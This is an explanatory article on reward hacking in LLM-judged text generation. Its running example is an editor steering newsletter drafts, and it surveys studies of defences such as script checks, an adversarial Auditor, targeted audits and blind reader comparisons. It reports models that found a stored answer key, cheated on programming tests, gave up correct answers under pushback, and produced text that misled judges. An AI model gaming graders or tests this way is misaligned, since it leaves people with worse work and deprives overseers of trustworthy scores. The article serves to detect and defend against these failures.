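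The judge was difficult to improve. After it was tuned on 15 code directories, its ratings exactly matched senior engineers' ratings on 80 percent of them. With the same prompt, it matched 51.9 percent of the labels on the full suite of 54 directories, which implies about 16 matches on the other 39, or 41 percent. The engineers had rated only the first 15, and a model calibrated to their ratings had labeled the rest, so some of the drop may come from errors in those labels. Fifteen examples were also too few to estimate the match rate precisely, since 12 matches out of 15 give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 55 to 93 percent.

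Four rounds of rewriting the rubric brought no improvement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement by 9 points, to 51.9 percent. Wahi concludes that restricting what a judge can do works better than giving it more advice.

In the resulting design, a script checks each proposed change first, and the judge can't overrule a rejection. The script counts the edits, for example, and confirms that the software can still read the output. If the judge also approves the change, the system reruns its training cases and keeps the new prompt only if the pass rate hasn't fallen. Over about 50 rounds, the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. The judge had approved six of these, but they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent.

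The newsletter could use a script that rejects any draft containing a name or number missing from the notes. It would catch an invented date but miss the invented story time, which includes no name or number. As Wahi concedes, rules catch only what their authors anticipated. Wahi's paper is one engineer's report on a single family of models, and none of its systems judged prose style.

Wahi also checks for unanticipated exploits with a test case that no system could pass without cheating. One such case, written by accident, exposed agents that had found a stored answer key and were scoring 100 percent. Without access to the key, they scored 68 percent. The editor could similarly add a fluent paragraph of nonsense to the drafts. If her grader passes it, she should distrust its other scores.

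### More graders, and graders without a memory

Averaging several graders' scores helps when one grader overrates a draft by chance, because the others will probably score it more fairly. But this depends on the graders making different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine LLM judges provided only as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of about 1,000 items, whereas with independent errors this would have happened on fewer than one item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges comparing pairs of answers provided as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family or the prompt style didn't eliminate the shared errors.

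The number of independent judges that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For the ten judges, ρ was 0.206, which gives 3.5.

Suppose errors in style scores are correlated to the same degree. When quality and error varied equally, choosing the best of 16 drafts with one grader raised quality by 1.25. Averaging ten graders would raise it by 1.56, averaging a hundred by 1.60, and using a perfect grader by 1.77. After the first few LLM judges, the editor would probably gain more from a different kind of grader, such as a phrase script or a style embedding, than from another LLM judge.

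A stronger grader makes fewer mistakes, but they may be of the same kinds. Mahmoud and colleagues trained against two graders, and the weaker one made about seven times as many errors in the model's favor as the stronger one. Yet both made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or checked only that the answer was on the right subject.

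The editor can prevent some of these errors by rewriting her rubric. Under its second point, a draft must include every fact in the notes and add no others. A judge might check only for missing facts and pass a draft that adds new ones, so she should make the two requirements separate points.

A judge can also start scoring too generously during a revision loop, as GPT-3.5 did when it had seen the earlier drafts of the essays. The editor's judge should therefore start each time with a new context that contains only the notes, the rubric and the drafts it has to compare. This takes almost no extra effort, but it can't remove a bias that is present from the first reading, such as a tendency to score literary nonsense highly.

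The generator can still learn what the judge accepts. In Wahi's system, the model that proposes changes retains the judge's objections for up to three attempts, so a change accepted on the third attempt may satisfy the judge without being an improvement.

### Training on the latest bad drafts

A grader is least reliable on text unlike its reference set, so one remedy is to keep adding the generator's newest high-scoring failures to the bad examples. The editor could review the top-scoring drafts each week, add the ones she dislikes to the rejected pile and retrain her grader. After she rejected a few paragraphs full of "'ll", the grader could learn that contractions help only up to a point.

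*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for failures. One model, the Hacker, is trained to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A small classifier, the Auditor, learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from answers that people preferred. It reads the numbers that the reward model computes internally before producing a score, rather than the text itself. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor detects it, so it has to keep finding new exploits. A store of older exploits that the Auditor still misses keeps it from forgetting them.

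The trained Auditor then helps train the real generator by estimating the probability A that an answer is genuine. The software multiplies the answer's reward by A raised to a power, usually 2, so an answer keeps 81 percent of its reward if A is 0.9 and 4 percent if A is 0.2.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on three kinds of exploit: abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, writing at unnecessary length, and passing programming tests without solving the problem.

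| Training | Abandons correct answers | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Cheats on code tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| No safeguard | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's output | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
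| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The KL penalty and the averaged reward models reduced all three exploits but lost much of the gain in helpfulness. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's output reduced the exploits further, and it is the method closest to what the editor could do by hand. The Auditor did best, with almost no loss of helpfulness.

Beigi and colleagues didn't test the method on style. The method requires access to the reward model's internal numbers, so it wouldn't work with a judge available only through a commercial service. It also can't correct faults in the original preferences. If the editor's approved paragraphs happen to name streets, the Auditor may treat a needless "on Mill Street" as genuine quality.

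### Occasional audits by a stronger grader

A careful check may be impractical to run on every draft, but an operator can run it on a few. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) examines how to choose them. Li, Wang and colleagues trained two small models with GRPO on programming and arithmetic tasks, where the models could fool a simple test but a stricter one could expose the cheating.

The method audits whole groups of answers, starting with those where the fewest answers passed the quick test. GRPO rewards an answer for scoring higher than the others in its group, so it reinforces a cheating answer most when no other answer passes. In a group of 16, a lone passing answer has an advantage of 3.75, compared with 0.56 for each passing answer when 12 pass.

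The size of the penalty for cheating also matters. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and in a group of four outputs, one passes by cheating and the other three fail. If the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, the cheat's advantage is 0.75 and the others' are −0.25. If an audit lowers the cheat's reward to 0, all four advantages become zero and the generator learns nothing from the group. If the audit lowers it to −1, the cheat's advantage becomes −0.75 and the others' become 0.25, so training pushes as hard against cheating as it would have pushed toward it without the audit.

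About a quarter of the programming answers were cheats when the audits began. Targeted audits of a third of the passing answers cut cheating to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When the audited groups were chosen at random, with the same penalty and budget, between 36 and 52 percent of answers were cheats at the end, not much better than the 53 percent without audits. Targeted audits also worked with a budget of 20 percent but failed at 10 percent, where 40 and 45 percent of answers were cheats in two runs.

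This method hasn't been tested on style either, and it assumes that the stricter check is reliable. Li and colleagues warn that training would push the generator toward any blind spots in that check. For the newsletter, the stricter check would be the editor or a stronger LLM judge, and neither is as dependable as a full set of programming tests.

Even a stronger judge can be badly misled. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B against a small judge that reasons before scoring. The trained model also got high scores from the much larger judge that had supplied the small one's training labels. On creative writing, it won about 90 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. The researchers read the outputs and found text that misled the judges instead of doing what the user had asked, which anyone would have noticed after reading a few of them.

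### A blind check for the newsletter

The editor needs a check that is not used for steering. She could set aside 100 sets of notes that the loop has never used, then have both the steered generator and the original write a paragraph from each. A reader who knows the newsletter would see each pair in random order, without labels, and choose A, B or a tie. Gandhi and colleagues used a similar comparison and found a failure that their judge's scores had not shown.

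Suppose there are no ties and the steered paragraphs win 60 of the 100 pairs. With p as the share of wins and n as the number of pairs, the Wilson formula gives a 95 percent interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For p = 0.6 and n = 100, the interval is (0.619 ± 0.098) / 1.038, or about 50 to 69 percent, so the true rate could be barely better than chance. With 240 wins in 400 pairs, the interval would narrow to about 55 to 65 percent.

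Three readers judging the same 100 pairs wouldn't provide 300 independent results, because they would tend to agree on an obviously bad draft, just as LLM judges do. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends caution for this reason, and one of its tests counts each pair once, however many judges vote on it. More readers do help to show whether a preference is widely shared.

A held-out judge from another model family can compare the same pairs and many more. Suppose the steered paragraphs win 90 percent of comparisons according to the training grader, 75 percent according to the held-out judge and 60 percent according to readers. Much of the apparent gain would then be specific to the grader. The readers' verdict should count most, because even Claude Opus 4.5's style ratings correlated only 0.35 with people's in Gandhi and colleagues' sample of 50 replies. The editor also shouldn't keep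 adjusting the loop until the held-out judge's scores are high, or that judge will become another grader to exploit.

Pair comparisons can miss a habit that is harmless in any one paragraph, like ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. A script can count every word and short phrase in a month of drafts and list those that have become more common since the steering began, including ones the grader doesn't measure. The editor's archive shows how often each phrase normally occurs. She could ignore any phrase found in fewer than five drafts, so that one long item about a bridge doesn't fill the list.

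She can measure variety by sorting the openings of 40 drafts. If 30 begin with a day, 6 with a place and 4 with a person, two drafts picked at random open the same way 58 percent of the time. If her own 40 paragraphs on similar subjects divide 16, 14 and 10, the figure is 33 percent. Comparing style embeddings could also reveal habits she hasn't thought to sort by.

She should decide beforehand what result would make her stop, such as a win rate below 50 percent or openings that match twice as often as her own do. If the generator fails the check, she can return to the last version that passed and add the worst drafts to her rejected pile. The next check will need new notes, because the old ones have influenced the grader.
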